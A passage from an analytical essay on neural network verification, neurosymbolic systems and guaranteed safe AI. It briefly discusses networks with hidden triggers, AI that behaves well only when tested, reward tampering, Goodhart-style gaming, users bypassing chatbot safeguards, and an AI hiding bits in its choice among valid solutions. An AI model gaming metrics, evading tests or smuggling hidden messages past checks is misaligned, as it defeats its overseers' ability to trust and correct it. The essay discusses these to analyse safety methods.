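Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a method that was always fast would also solve thousands of other problems that have resisted fast solutions for decades. Ataei found a similar limit for attention. If the query can vary, finding a single head's worst case can be NP-hard with only two tokens. Once the attention scores can move by a fixed amount, no method that is always fast can even approximate the worst case well, unless all those other problems have fast solutions too.

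These results concern the worst case, and practical problems are often easier. Logic solvers already handle problems with millions of variables, even though the general problem they solve is also NP-complete. In one of the competition's benchmarks, four tools solved all 100 logic puzzles, which had up to 100 variables and were rewritten as neural networks. Ataei also found that a head's exact worst case is easy to compute if the query is fixed, or if the only permitted changes are substitutions from a list. A developer can therefore quickly determine whether any of 20 listed synonyms changes one head's output, but doing the same for a whole language model remains unsolved.

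Better methods have sped up verification of the aircraft collision networks. Verification originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

Better hardware helped, but it can't explain this progress on its own. In the worst case, ten times the computing power lets a verifier handle only about three more undecided units, so a method that leaves 20 fewer units undecided helps as much as a millionfold increase in computing power. If the critics are right that scaling has drawn researchers away, losing them may have hurt verification more than a shortage of chips has, because verification depends so much on new ideas.

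Interest in the verification competitions is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools on 16 main benchmarks, and the 2026 competition ranked 13 tools on 24. But alpha-beta-CROWN has won every year since 2021. The largest network in 2026, VGG-16, was already in the 2022 competition, although language models grew enormously in those years. The 2026 winner still couldn't solve 38% of the vision transformer benchmark, which dates from 2023.

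The 2026 competition would have taken about 80 days on a single cloud computer if every tool had used all the time available on every problem, and the organisers still worried about the cost. That cost is tiny next to the price of training one leading AI system, so it is hard to argue that anyone has fairly tested what verification could do with serious funding.

Vibecheck, which came second, makes it less clear that a lack of programmers holds the field back. Two people at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and it solved 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than the winner. One of them, Stanley Bak, had worked on verification for years, and the tool mostly combines known techniques. Still, a product of scaling greatly reduced the work of building a verifier. But it didn't remove the limits that verifiers share. On the hardest certified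 training problems, Vibecheck solved 33 of 60 and alpha-beta-CROWN solved 38.

More effort would probably extend proofs to larger image networks, controllers and small transformers within a few years. There is much less reason to expect proofs about everything a frontier language model might do, because the number of cases can grow exponentially and current bounds get looser with every layer. A better record of progress would help test this. The competition's total scores can't be compared across years because its benchmarks change, and Ladner and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks designed to track progress. A fixed series of transformers, each ten times larger than the last, would show whether verifiers are catching up with larger models.

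## Experiments with neurosymbolic systems

In several recent experiments, systems that combine a neural network with explicit rules beat neural networks alone, and some of them used far less energy. Most of these tests involved puzzles, household tasks or robot tasks with a few fixed rules. On ARC-AGI-2, where each task has a different rule that the system has to work out, the largest neural models are far ahead. But leading models now write programs and use solvers too, so people disagree about which approach accounts for the results.

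### How a rule can train a network

DeepProbLog is a programming language that combines neural networks with logic and probability. Sinha and colleagues use it to add handwritten digits. For each of two images, a neural network assigns a probability to every digit from 0 to 9, and a logic program contains the rule for addition.

Suppose the network reads the first image as 1 (80%) or 7 (20%), and the second as 2 (90%) or 7 (10%). If the two readings are independent, the program can multiply their probabilities:

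| First digit | Second digit | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
| 7 | 2 | 9 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
| 1 | 7 | 8 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| 7 | 7 | 14 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |

The sum is therefore 3 with a probability of 0.72. If two combinations gave the same sum, the program would add their probabilities.

The training data include the sum for each pair of images but not the digits. If the correct sum is 3, the loss is −ln(0.72), or about 0.33. Only a 1 and a 2 produce that sum here, so training makes both readings more likely. If their probabilities rose to 90% and 95%, the probability of 3 would rise to 85.5% and the loss would fall to 0.16. If the correct sum is 9, the loss is 1.71, and training moves the network's reading of the first image away from 1 and towards 7, even though nobody labelled that image.

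This works because DeepProbLog translates the logic into a circuit of additions and multiplications, which ordinary training methods can handle. DeepProbLog considers every combination of digits. Scallop, a similar system, can keep only the most probable combinations, which is faster but less exact.

The network also doesn't have to learn addition, which should help it with problems longer than those it trained on. Marra and colleagues cite an experiment in which a neurosymbolic system trained on short sequences of digits was better than neural systems at adding longer ones.

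### Right answers from the wrong symbols

A network can get every sum right while misreading every digit. If each training pair contains one even and one odd digit, the network could read every even digit as one higher and every odd digit as one lower. It would read a 4 and a 3 as a 5 and a 2, which also add up to 7. The mistake would show only with two even digits or two odd ones. For example, a 2 and a 4 would give 8 instead of 6. Including pairs of identical digits in the training data prevents this, because two 4s add up to 8 only if the network reads a 4 as a 4.

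Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. The driving system that treats pedestrians as red lights has the same problem if its training data show only whether the car should stop. Neither more data of the same kind nor a larger network would help.

The system's explanations wouldn't reveal the mistake either. It would explain its answer of 7 as 5 + 2, and only someone who looked at the images would see that this is wrong.

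A small set of labelled digit images would reveal the problem at once. Developers can also train the network on labels for the symbols, but then they lose the advantage of needing only the sums. Marra and colleagues describe two options that take less work. A pretrained model can supply the labels, though it may pass on its own errors, or users can correct the symbols as they go, if they understand what the symbols mean.

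### Rules that block actions

A shield uses explicit rules to block an agent's forbidden actions. In a self-driving car, it has to block actions that would leave too little room to brake, as well as those that would immediately cause a collision. A car that slows by 5 metres per second every second needs v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second, which is 10 metres at 10 metres per second and 14.4 metres at 12. If an obstacle is 12 metres away and the network outputs a command to accelerate from 10 to 12 metres per second, the shield has to block the command.

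A formula is enough for one stationary obstacle. In traffic, the shield would have to account for what several other drivers might do over the next few seconds, and the number of possibilities grows quickly. Designers can add a safety margin to allow for sensor errors in measuring distance, but if the margin is too large, the car would hardly move.

Shields can also be useful during training, because a robot that learns by trial and error would otherwise have to fall down stairs before it learned to avoid falling.

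The same method can rule out actions that are impossible rather than dangerous. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a model that handles images and text explores its surroundings and records what it finds as symbols. It then plans the task, but at each step it can choose only actions that the rules allow in the current situation, so it can't, for example, take milk out of a closed fridge. A search procedure tries sequences of actions and spends most of its time on the promising ones.

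The rules determine which actions are possible at each step, so the model doesn't have to. This is an advantage in a kitchen whose rules someone has written down, but most kitchens contain things the rules don't cover.

### Robots and planning

Many robots now use vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Is Not Right*, compared such models with a hybrid on the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the robot has to move a stack of blocks one at a time without ever putting a larger block on a smaller one. In the hybrid, a symbolic planner chooses the moves and learned controllers carry them out. Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* gives the results:

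| | Hybrid | Neural models |
|---|---|---|
| Success with three blocks | 95% | 34% |
| Success with four blocks (not in training) | 78% | 0% |
| Training time | 34 minutes | Over a day and a half |
| Training energy | About 1% of the neural model's | 100% |

The longer solution accounts for much of the neural models' collapse. Three blocks take at least 7 moves and four take at least 15. If moves succeed independently, a 34% success rate over 7 moves means that each move succeeds about 86% of the time, which predicts a success rate of only about 10% over 15 moves. On the same assumption, the hybrid's moves succeed about 99% of the time, which predicts a 90% success rate with four blocks. It solved 78%, so the new puzzle was harder for the hybrid as well, even allowing for the extra moves.

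In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus took the experiment as evidence that hybrids generalise far better. That is fair for this puzzle, but it is close to ideal for a planner because the rules never change and a short list of which block is on which describes the whole situation. A robot that has to fold laundry or calm a frightened dog doesn't have such a complete description to work from.

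*SYMBOLIZER* (2026) tested what the planner contributes. A vision-language model read the facts from an image, and then either a symbolic search or a vision-language model planned the moves. The symbolic search was far better in every setting it tested, including the Tower of Hanoi, stacking blocks and kitchen tasks. This supports the conclusion that vision-language models can be good enough at describing a scene but still bad at planning many steps ahead.

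Neural robot models are improving quickly, but a hybrid described in *NS-VLA* (2026) outperformed two kinds of them on LIBERO-Long, a set of longer tasks for simulated robots. The hybrid, which breaks an instruction into steps, completed 57.9% of the tasks after the first step, compared with 25.0% and 40.9% for the neural models. Another neural model, rewarded only for finishing a task, failed in all 640 attempts and so had no success to learn from. The hybrid's training method produced 195 successes.

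A few months later, *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, had raised a neural model's score on LIBERO-Long from 17.3% to 97.6%. The method identifies which groups of actions contributed to a success. The two papers used different set-ups, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But a hybrid could do only slightly better than 97.6% on those tasks, and the result suggests that the earlier failure had more to do with the training method than with neural networks themselves.

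A planner can still save energy. *SkipVLA* (2026) lets classical planning handle some of a robot's movements so the robot runs its neural model less often. On three pick-and-place tasks with real objects, this cut the energy per successful attempt by an average of 52.4% for one neural model and 29.1% for another. There were only 20 attempts per task, and the savings are much smaller than the 99% saving in training energy in the Tower of Hanoi experiment.

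### DARPA's test of assured hybrids

DARPA's programme on assured neurosymbolic learning and reasoning (ANSR) should have provided a broader test. DARPA (2022) argued that learned systems are opaque and fragile, while symbolic ones can come with assurances but cope badly with real-world uncertainty. It hypothesised that a system that closely combined the two would handle situations unlike its training data and provide evidence that people could trust it.

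DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) announced the teams, along with plans for three phases and a live reconnaissance exercise. For an interim evaluation in the first phase, the teams trained and tested their systems in a simulator built by Microsoft and the contractor STR. *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (2024) explains that the simulator gave the neural networks drone camera images and gave the symbolic parts mission goals and constraints. The simulator also supported attacks designed to fool the systems.

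DARPA doesn't seem to have published scores for the programme as a whole, although Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) judged from the programme's budget that it was probably nearly complete. The report also argued that the programme wouldn't exist if purely neural systems were sure to succeed. That shows DARPA had doubts about those systems when it started the programme, but not whether the doubts were justified. Scores for hybrids and neural systems on the same missions would be unusually good evidence, because government evaluators helped run the tests.

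### AlexNot and the ARC-AGI tests

The hybrids in the experiments above worked on tasks with short, stable rules. ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, is much harder for such systems. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The system has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles have the same rule, so programmers can't write the rules in advance, and there are too few examples to train a neural network in the usual way. People typically spend a little over two minutes on a puzzle, and most people can solve most of them.

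In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program called AlexNot that attempts these puzzles without a neural network. It looks for the program that describes the examples most briefly. Suppose the answers to three examples are each a grid of 100 cells in ten possible colours. Listing every cell would take about 1,000 bits. A program that mirrors the original grids might take 20 bits, reproduce the answers exactly and also give an answer for the new grid. AlexNot finds such programs by changing promising ones and keeping the versions that work better. Detectors for basic patterns guide the search, and a person can read the resulting program.

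AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles. It took 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, at a cost of $0.000035. Case and Danger then combined it with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest. According to ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the benchmark, NVARC had scored 24.03% at about $0.20 per puzzle. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the scores of current models:

| System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Puzzles |
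|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | 13.33% | Public |
| NVARC | 24.03% | Private |
| AlexNot with NVARC | 31.53% | Contest leaderboard |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 10.3% | ARC Prize's tests |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | ARC Prize's tests |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | ARC Prize's tests |
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | ARC Prize's tests |

The combined score is the most interesting result for the critics because it suggests that the symbolic program finds some rules that the neural one misses. The total would be about 37% if AlexNot and NVARC solved entirely different puzzles, and no higher than NVARC's own score if AlexNot solved only puzzles that NVARC could also solve. The actual total was 31.53%, so a little over half of the puzzles AlexNot solved seem to be ones that NVARC didn't. This estimate is rough because the scores come from different sets of puzzles.

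The cost estimate assumes a low price for computing, less than half a cent per hour on one processor core. At ten times that price, AlexNot would still be more than 500 times cheaper than NVARC. AlexNot also scored higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial model from July 2026, though again on different puzzles.

None of this brings AlexNot anywhere near the best neural models. An informative next experiment would be to give it 5,000 times as much computing power, which would cost about as much as NVARC. If its score rose steadily, Sutton's objection to symbolic methods would be weaker. If its score levelled off at 15%, the low cost would matter much less. Case and Danger present AlexNot as a sign that more symbolic reasoning could make AI cheaper and easier to check, but they don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

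A second version of AlexNot finds equations instead of grid rules. It rediscovered equations from physics, the life sciences and business using small, noisy sets of measurements. Scientists often want a short formula, so finding equations may be a more promising use of AlexNot than competing with GPT-6.2 on puzzles.

### Do hybrids scale?

*REASON* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared neurosymbolic systems with language models of different sizes on reasoning, mathematics and question answering. The neurosymbolic systems were consistently more accurate than language models of similar size, and smaller ones matched or beat much larger commercial models. If this holds generally, scaling alone is a more expensive way to improve reasoning than adding a solver.

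But a model's size is a poor measure of a hybrid's total compute, because the solver has few parameters but can take a long time to run. In six hybrids that Wan and colleagues examined, the symbolic and probabilistic parts took between 35% and 64% of the running time. One of them, a text-editing system called Ctrl-G, took over five minutes to do a single task on a desktop graphics chip. The comparison also doesn't show how quickly hybrids improve with compute, since they could be better at every size and still gain less from each tenfold increase.

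These measurements give some support to Hooker's argument about hardware. Matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks, used 97% of a graphics chip's computing capacity, while logic operations used 15%. In AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's hybrid system for geometry problems, the symbolic part did 19% of the arithmetic but took 64% of the time.

Wan and colleagues designed a chip for this kind of reasoning and estimate that it would be 12 to 50 times faster than ordinary graphics chips. Speeding up only the symbolic part would help less, because the neural part would still take as long as before. If the symbolic part takes 64% of the time and becomes 50 times faster, the whole system becomes about 2.7 times faster.

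Hardware can't remove the mathematical difficulty. To calculate the exact probability that a rule holds, a program may have to add up the probabilities of every combination of symbols that satisfies it. This problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle, which can be much harder than finding one.

Marra and colleagues reply that exact calculation isn't always necessary and that the structure of some problems makes it easier. For example, two ten-digit numbers have 10²⁰ possible combinations of digits, but a program that adds them column by column needs to consider only 200 cases per column (100 pairs of digits, with or without a carried 1), or 2,000 in total.

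When there is no such structure, a program can stop early and still give a reliable range. Suppose the combinations it has examined have a total probability of 90%, and the ones that satisfy the rule have a total probability of 70%. The exact answer must then be between 70% and 80%, which is enough to show that a 60% requirement is met but not to determine whether a 75% requirement is. Marra and colleagues also point to a hybrid for protein design that uses approximations in training and can handle several thousand interacting amino acids.

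Approximations can weaken the guarantees of neurosymbolic systems. A rough calculation may be good enough to train a network, but a safety certificate may need a much more exact one, which takes more computation. These systems can therefore be easier to scale for training than for certifying safety, where guarantees matter more.

Some of the overhead comes from one way of building hybrids. PNNL's *NeuroSymbolic Approaches as a Vector for Assured Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found significant limits in systems that are trained by calculating back through the logic, as DeepProbLog is. The US national laboratory instead tried sampling possible symbols, running an ordinary program on them and estimating from the results how the network should change. This lets developers use existing software as the symbolic part, but the estimates are noisier than an exact calculation.

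### What rules add as networks improve

A test on computer programs gives some idea of how the value of symbolic help changes as language models improve. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues, 2026) deals with loops, the parts of a program that repeat. To prove something about a loop, a verifier usually needs a statement that stays true however often the loop runs. For example, if x and y both start at 0 and each repetition adds 1 to x and 2 to y, then y = 2x is true at the start and after every repetition.

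Finding such statements is difficult, and no method works for every program. Pirzada and colleagues' system first tries simple comparisons between the variables, then gets suggestions from a language model. A verifier checks every suggestion, so a wrong one can waste time but can't lead to a false proof.

The best version solved 431 of 499 problems. The simple baselines, which used no language model, solved 75. The weakest model solved 307 with the verifier alone and 342 with the symbolic help added. The stronger models gained less from this help, presumably because they could already find many of the same statements. All the models, including the strongest, still needed the verifier to prove that their guesses were correct.

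Explicit rules seem to be most useful where the rules are short, people already know them and a mistake at one step ruins everything that follows. Puzzles, scheduling, program verification and some kinds of robot planning fit this description. Marra and colleagues add protein design, where a protein may have to meet several exact requirements, such as its electrical charge and the number of each amino acid. Neural networks have the advantage when the rules are unknown or too numerous to write down, as they are in most conversation.

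### Have large models absorbed the alternative?

Marra and colleagues write that symbolic methods are already central to the most advanced models. Language models use solvers and proof checkers when generating answers, and developers use such tools to check answers during training. AlphaProof is a well-known example. If all this counts as neurosymbolic AI, the largest companies are among its main developers.

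OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra goes further by writing symbolic tools for itself. ARC Prize tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model invented a compact notation to record the positions of objects, the rules of a game and its plan. When it could also run code, it wrote programs to find its way through a maze, handle fights, predict the movements of guards and check its predictions against what happened in the game.

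Knoop and Chollet (2024), in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, argued that deep learning wouldn't be enough for the original ARC puzzles and that systems would also have to write programs. Two months later, OpenAI's o3 model did very well on the puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* concluded that enlarging the previous generation of models could not have produced that result, so critics of scaling can reasonably say that they predicted this. Chollet, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, described o3 as searching through possible programs, guided by deep learning. These "programs" were chains of thought in ordinary language, so the term applies only loosely.

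Defenders of scaling can say that nobody gave Astra a planner or wrote down the rules of the games. It learned to write its own tools through general training with a great deal of compute. On this view, a language model that uses Python as a tool is not a victory for symbolic AI. Search and learning, the two methods Sutton favours, also fairly describe what o3 does. In the online discussion *LLM + interpreter is considered neurosymbolic rather than just ‘scale.’*, people argued over which label fits such a system, and the scores alone can't settle that.

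Whether companies have neglected the alternative therefore depends on how broadly one defines it. A strict definition would require people to supply the rules and be able to check the system against them. Astra's programs don't meet that definition because the model wrote them for its own use, and comparing predictions with events in a game doesn't prove that the programs are correct.

Astra's best scores also depended on reasoning that outsiders can't read. When it could carry forward only its visible notes, it scored at most 62.7%. When OpenAI's software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves, Astra scored up to 99.9%, for less money. This is good news for people who want symbolic methods mainly for their performance, but Astra's notes leave out much of what made it play so well.

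## Would a more verifiable system be easier to align?

A system is easier to keep within limits if engineers can state the limits precisely and prove that it obeys them. This makes the system safer, but alignment also requires it to pursue what people intend. A proof can't show that anyone has stated those intentions well, and nobody can yet write them down for a general assistant. Developers of scaled models can correct many of the failures they know about, but they can't rule out others.

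### A guarantee in three parts

Dalrymple and colleagues call their proposal guaranteed safe AI. It needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, or at least a limit on the probability that it fails to. Either result holds if the world model is right.

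Suppose a neural network controls the valves of a tank in a chemical plant, and the pressure must never exceed 10 bar. Once a second, a small program reads the gauge and can override the network. The engineers' world model makes these assumptions:

- The pressure never rises by more than 0.3 bar per second.
- The gauge is never wrong by more than 0.1 bar.
- If the program closes the inlet and opens the relief valve, the pressure stops rising within two seconds and then falls.

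The program overrides the network whenever the gauge shows more than 9.0 bar, and we can prove that this is enough. At the last reading of 9.0 or less before an override, the true pressure is at most 9.1 bar, so it is at most 9.4 a second later, when the next reading triggers the override. The pressure can rise by another 0.6, to at most 10.0, while the relief valve takes effect, and then it falls. As long as the first reading is 9.0 or less, the pressure never exceeds the limit.

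The proof would hold even if the network gave random commands. This is why the approach can work with a scaled network that nobody understands. But every part of it depends on something the proof can't establish:

| Part | In the example | What has to be true of the real plant |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The pressure never exceeds 10 bar | The tank can withstand 10 bar, and pressure is the only danger that matters |
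| World model | The three assumptions above | No valve sticks, no gauge corrodes and no unexpected reaction speeds up the rise |
| Verifier | The argument from 9.0 to 10.0 bar | The program runs as written, and the network can't reach the valves without it |

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for uncertainty about the world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each step, the system meets its specification for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million per second, the tank is safe for a day with a probability of at least about 92%, but over a year the formula guarantees practically nothing. A 99% guarantee for a year would require an ε of about one in three billion per second.

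This calculation is pessimistic because it treats every error in the model as a disaster. If the pressure briefly rises too fast while the tank is at 5 bar, for example, nothing happens. Still, the guarantee can be weak even when the proof is perfect, and better gauges may then improve safety more than better mathematics would. Two gauges that each fail once in a thousand uses would fail together only once in a million if their failures were independent, but the same frost could disable both.

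### Why not just test the system?

Tests can find unsafe behaviour but can't show that there is none left. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. Someone could also give a network a hidden trigger for unsafe behaviour that is extremely hard to find without already knowing it. Or a system could recognise that it is being tested and behave well only then.

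Some proponents of verifiable AI compare it with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a good argument for calculating risks in advance but a weaker one for formal proof, since engineers made bridges safer mostly with approximate calculations and generous safety margins.

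Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go much further in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that proof is the only sure way to control AI that is smarter than people. No AI, however clever, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. Checking a proof is also far easier than finding one, and a proof checker for the mathematical language Metamath can be written in only 300 lines of Python.

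In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, AI systems write programs that come with proofs of compliance, and secure hardware runs only those programs. Similar hardware would check a drone's or a DNA synthesiser's actions before they happen. Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect most of these programs to be neural networks. Neural networks would discover useful methods, and other AI tools would turn those methods into ordinary code. They expect little loss of performance, because they think the advantage of neural networks is in learning methods rather than in running them.

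Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that there is no alternative starts from a theorem by Kurt Gödel. It implies that if a statement is true in every situation its assumptions allow, it has a proof. A computer has a finite number of states, so if there is no proof that it is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe. They expect a powerful hostile AI to find that way.

The first step is sound if the description of the computer is complete. But the theorem doesn't show that every system without a known proof will fail, because a proof can exist and be far too long to find, and an attacker may never find a flaw that exists. It does support the weaker claim that a good test record is less reassuring when somebody is trying to cause a failure, because an intelligent attacker looks for the rare cases that random tests miss.

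### Does a proof about a model protect anyone?

In the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that proofs cover a simplified model rather than the world. Engineers verified the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their guarantee didn't cover the landing itself, or even a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson adds that most serious threats from AI are too complicated to model, and nobody has the detailed data about the starting situation that such a model would need.

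Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be reliable without being exact. It has to include everything that might happen, but it can also include things that never would. The tank's model only sets an upper limit on how fast the pressure can rise, rather than predicting the pressure itself, and the only starting data it needs is one gauge reading.

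This caution restricts how the plant can run. If the engineers could rule out only rises of more than 3 bar per second, the program would have to intervene at 0.9 bar instead of 9.0, and the plant could hardly operate. The problem is extreme for models of people, because a reliable one has to allow for almost anything a person might do. One reader of Ammann's essay asked how anyone could build such a model of human psychology, and another comment called the claim that useful ones are feasible "risible".

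Monitoring a system for surprises is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the world model and monitoring can reveal that the model is wrong. The second comment also argued that a guarantee would make monitoring pointless, but that objection is weak for this reason. If the tank's pressure ever rises by 0.4 bar in a second, the plant should switch to a more cautious controller. Ammann recommends this kind of backup. A proof then has to show only that the backup can still take over safely, which may require predicting just a few seconds ahead.

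In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who developed a popular tool for testing software, argues that with a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that time working out what could go wrong and why. For the tank, the two activities are nearly the same, because the list of assumptions is a list of things that could go wrong. If the list is written formally, a verifier will also detect when a necessary assumption is missing. For a threat that nobody can model well, most of the work would be in the modelling, and the proof would add little.

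Hatfield-Dodds also says that a network with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools, and the results of this year's verification competition support that. But this objection applies to proofs about the network itself, and guaranteed safe AI can avoid such proofs by checking what the network does.

### The DNA example

Both sides often use machines that make DNA as an example. Tegmark and Omohundro want such machines to refuse to operate without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that proving a sequence harmless to humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and predicting a sequence's effects exactly would require quantum chemistry.

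One reply is to prove something narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. A biosafety board could draw up a list of forbidden sequences, and engineers would then need to prove only that the machine compares every order with the list. That looks feasible, but the guarantee would cover only the sequences on the list, so it would miss a new virus designed by an AI. A list of permitted sequences would close this gap but block most new research. In both cases, people have to make the difficult biological judgement before the proof begins.

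Ammann suggests a more ambitious test for new viruses. A virus has to enter human cells to infect someone, so a program could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of a human cell. If no pair allowed entry, the virus couldn't infect anyone. The program would need to model a tiny patch of cell membrane instead of a whole body. The test would also block some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells too.

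This is a good example of narrowing a problem, but the remaining problem is still large. The program would have to be right about every pair of proteins, including proteins that no biologist has studied, which Ammann accepts is beyond current abilities. The program also wouldn't cover DNA that is dangerous in other ways, such as instructions for making a toxin.

### Probabilities, hardware and hidden messages

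Dickson says that advocates promise a failure rate of zero, which no engineered system in the physical world has achieved. Martinez Suñe replies that a specification can itself include probabilities. Ammann's example is a guarantee that a part has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C while it operates. This reply defends the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, which allows for such limits, better than it defends Tegmark and Omohundro's stronger claims. A proof also depends on the probabilities it is given. It can correctly combine the failure rates of two valves, but finding those rates takes measurements.

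The owner of a verified machine also can't easily tell whether it matches the design in the proof. The factory could have made a mistake, or someone could have added a secret connection. Ammann proposes cryptographic signatures and hardware that reveals tampering. These would help, but the owner would then have to trust the factory that made the secure chip.

An AI could also hide a message in solutions that pass every check. If 1,024 pump designs all meet the specification, the choice among them can carry 10 bits, and a thousand such choices can carry 10,000 bits. Ammann proposes accepting a solution only if it comes with a proof that no other solution exists. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, so its choice could carry only one bit. This would work for some mathematical problems, but most engineering problems have many acceptable solutions. For those, designers would need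 to limit the choice by adding rules such as "the cheapest design, and the lightest if there is a tie".

### Can anyone write the specification?

Suppose a program protects a tank by opening a relief valve whenever the gauge shows more than 9.0 bar. If the tank contains a toxic gas, the program could poison the neighbours while complying with its specification. The engineers could add a rule against releasing gas, but then there may be times when no action satisfies both rules. A verifier can find this conflict before the plant opens, which is one of the best arguments for writing specifications formally. However, it only checks the rules it is given, so it can't detect that the engineers forgot to include one that protects the neighbours.

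A specification for a chatbot could leave out many more things. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a rule against harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but nobody can reliably read a network's beliefs.

Designers can use a measurable substitute for what they want, but substitutes often stop working when a system optimises for them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose a hospital measures its patients' health by how few return within a month. That may work well until an AI improves the figure by making appointments hard to get. More capable systems need more accurate specifications because they are better at finding the gaps.

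A system could learn the specification from people's choices, but different goals can explain the same choices. Someone who always buys the cheapest coffee may want to save money or may prefer the taste, and observing more of the same purchases won't reveal which. Developers could instead write the rule in logic and use a neural network to interpret words such as "pedestrian". The rule "never drive into a pedestrian" is then easy to read, but its guarantee depends on the network having learned the right meaning of "pedestrian". Neurosymbolic systems can learn the wrong meanings, a failure known as a reasoning shortcut.

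Dalrymple and colleagues reply that other approaches to safety also require people to state what they want from a system. With their approach, outsiders can at least read the specifications, dispute them and reuse them for the next system. They also suggest stating requirements for the whole system where the parts are hard to specify. For example, engineers can define a collision between a car and an object without defining what every object looks like to a camera.

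This works where harm can be defined physically. Ammann says that guaranteed safe AI is meant to contain a very advanced system, not to shape its goals or thoughts, so that people can use its answers for things like power grids and supply chains. Ammann also says it is unlikely to produce safe chatbots. This is a significant concession that bears on the critics' claim, because a contained system doesn't have to be aligned. The proof for the chemical plant would hold even if the network were trying to blow up the tank.

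Hatfield-Dodds doubts that containment will last, because anyone can turn a tool that only answers questions into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and automatically carrying out each answer. A checker between the answers and the outside world would still work, provided that everyone who runs a powerful model uses one. Getting everyone to use one depends more on laws and control of the hardware than on the AI's design.

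### Would readable rules help?

A symbolic planner has a clear advantage over a neural network because its goal is written down, so developers can tell what it is trying to achieve and change it. A neural network may learn the wrong goal even from a perfect training signal. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to take control of its reward instead of doing what earned it. A planner avoids this problem because it pursues exactly the goal it is given.

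A symbolic planner pursues a badly stated goal as exactly as a well-stated one. If told to minimise pressure in a chemical plant's tank, it might shut the plant down for good. A language model would probably infer that the owners want to keep producing chemicals, because it has learned a lot about what people usually mean. Symbolic designs therefore make it easier to give a system a particular goal and harder to give it a vague but sensible one. Which matters more depends on the task. A system that follows instructions literally suits railway signalling but would make a poor personal assistant.

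Readability also stops being useful at some size, because a person can understand any rule in a large system without understanding what the system will do. Reading a million rules at one per minute would take about eight years of full-time work, and Cyc is many times larger. The reader would also have to consider how the rules interact, and a million rules form about 500 billion pairs.

Still, a solver can search for a combination of rules that would open two valves at once, even if there are too many rules for anyone to read. If it finds one, developers can trace the problem to particular rules and correct them, which is usually much harder in a neural network. The advantage is that developers can ask precise questions and get reliable answers, so it is of little use if they don't know what to ask.

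### What the impossibility results rule out

Several recent papers prove that perfect safety checks are impossible. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that reads programs and decides whether they may run. One program searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden if it finds one. It is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still unknown when Pérez-Acle wrote. Observing the program for a million steps may not show whether it will ever do the forbidden thing.

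In general, a gatekeeper can eventually catch every program that takes a forbidden action, but no set of checkable rules can approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones. For some requirements, such as never revealing a secret, the gatekeeper can't even catch every violation. With a time limit, it can in principle determine whether any program meets these requirements, but for some programs this would take nearly all of the time allowed.

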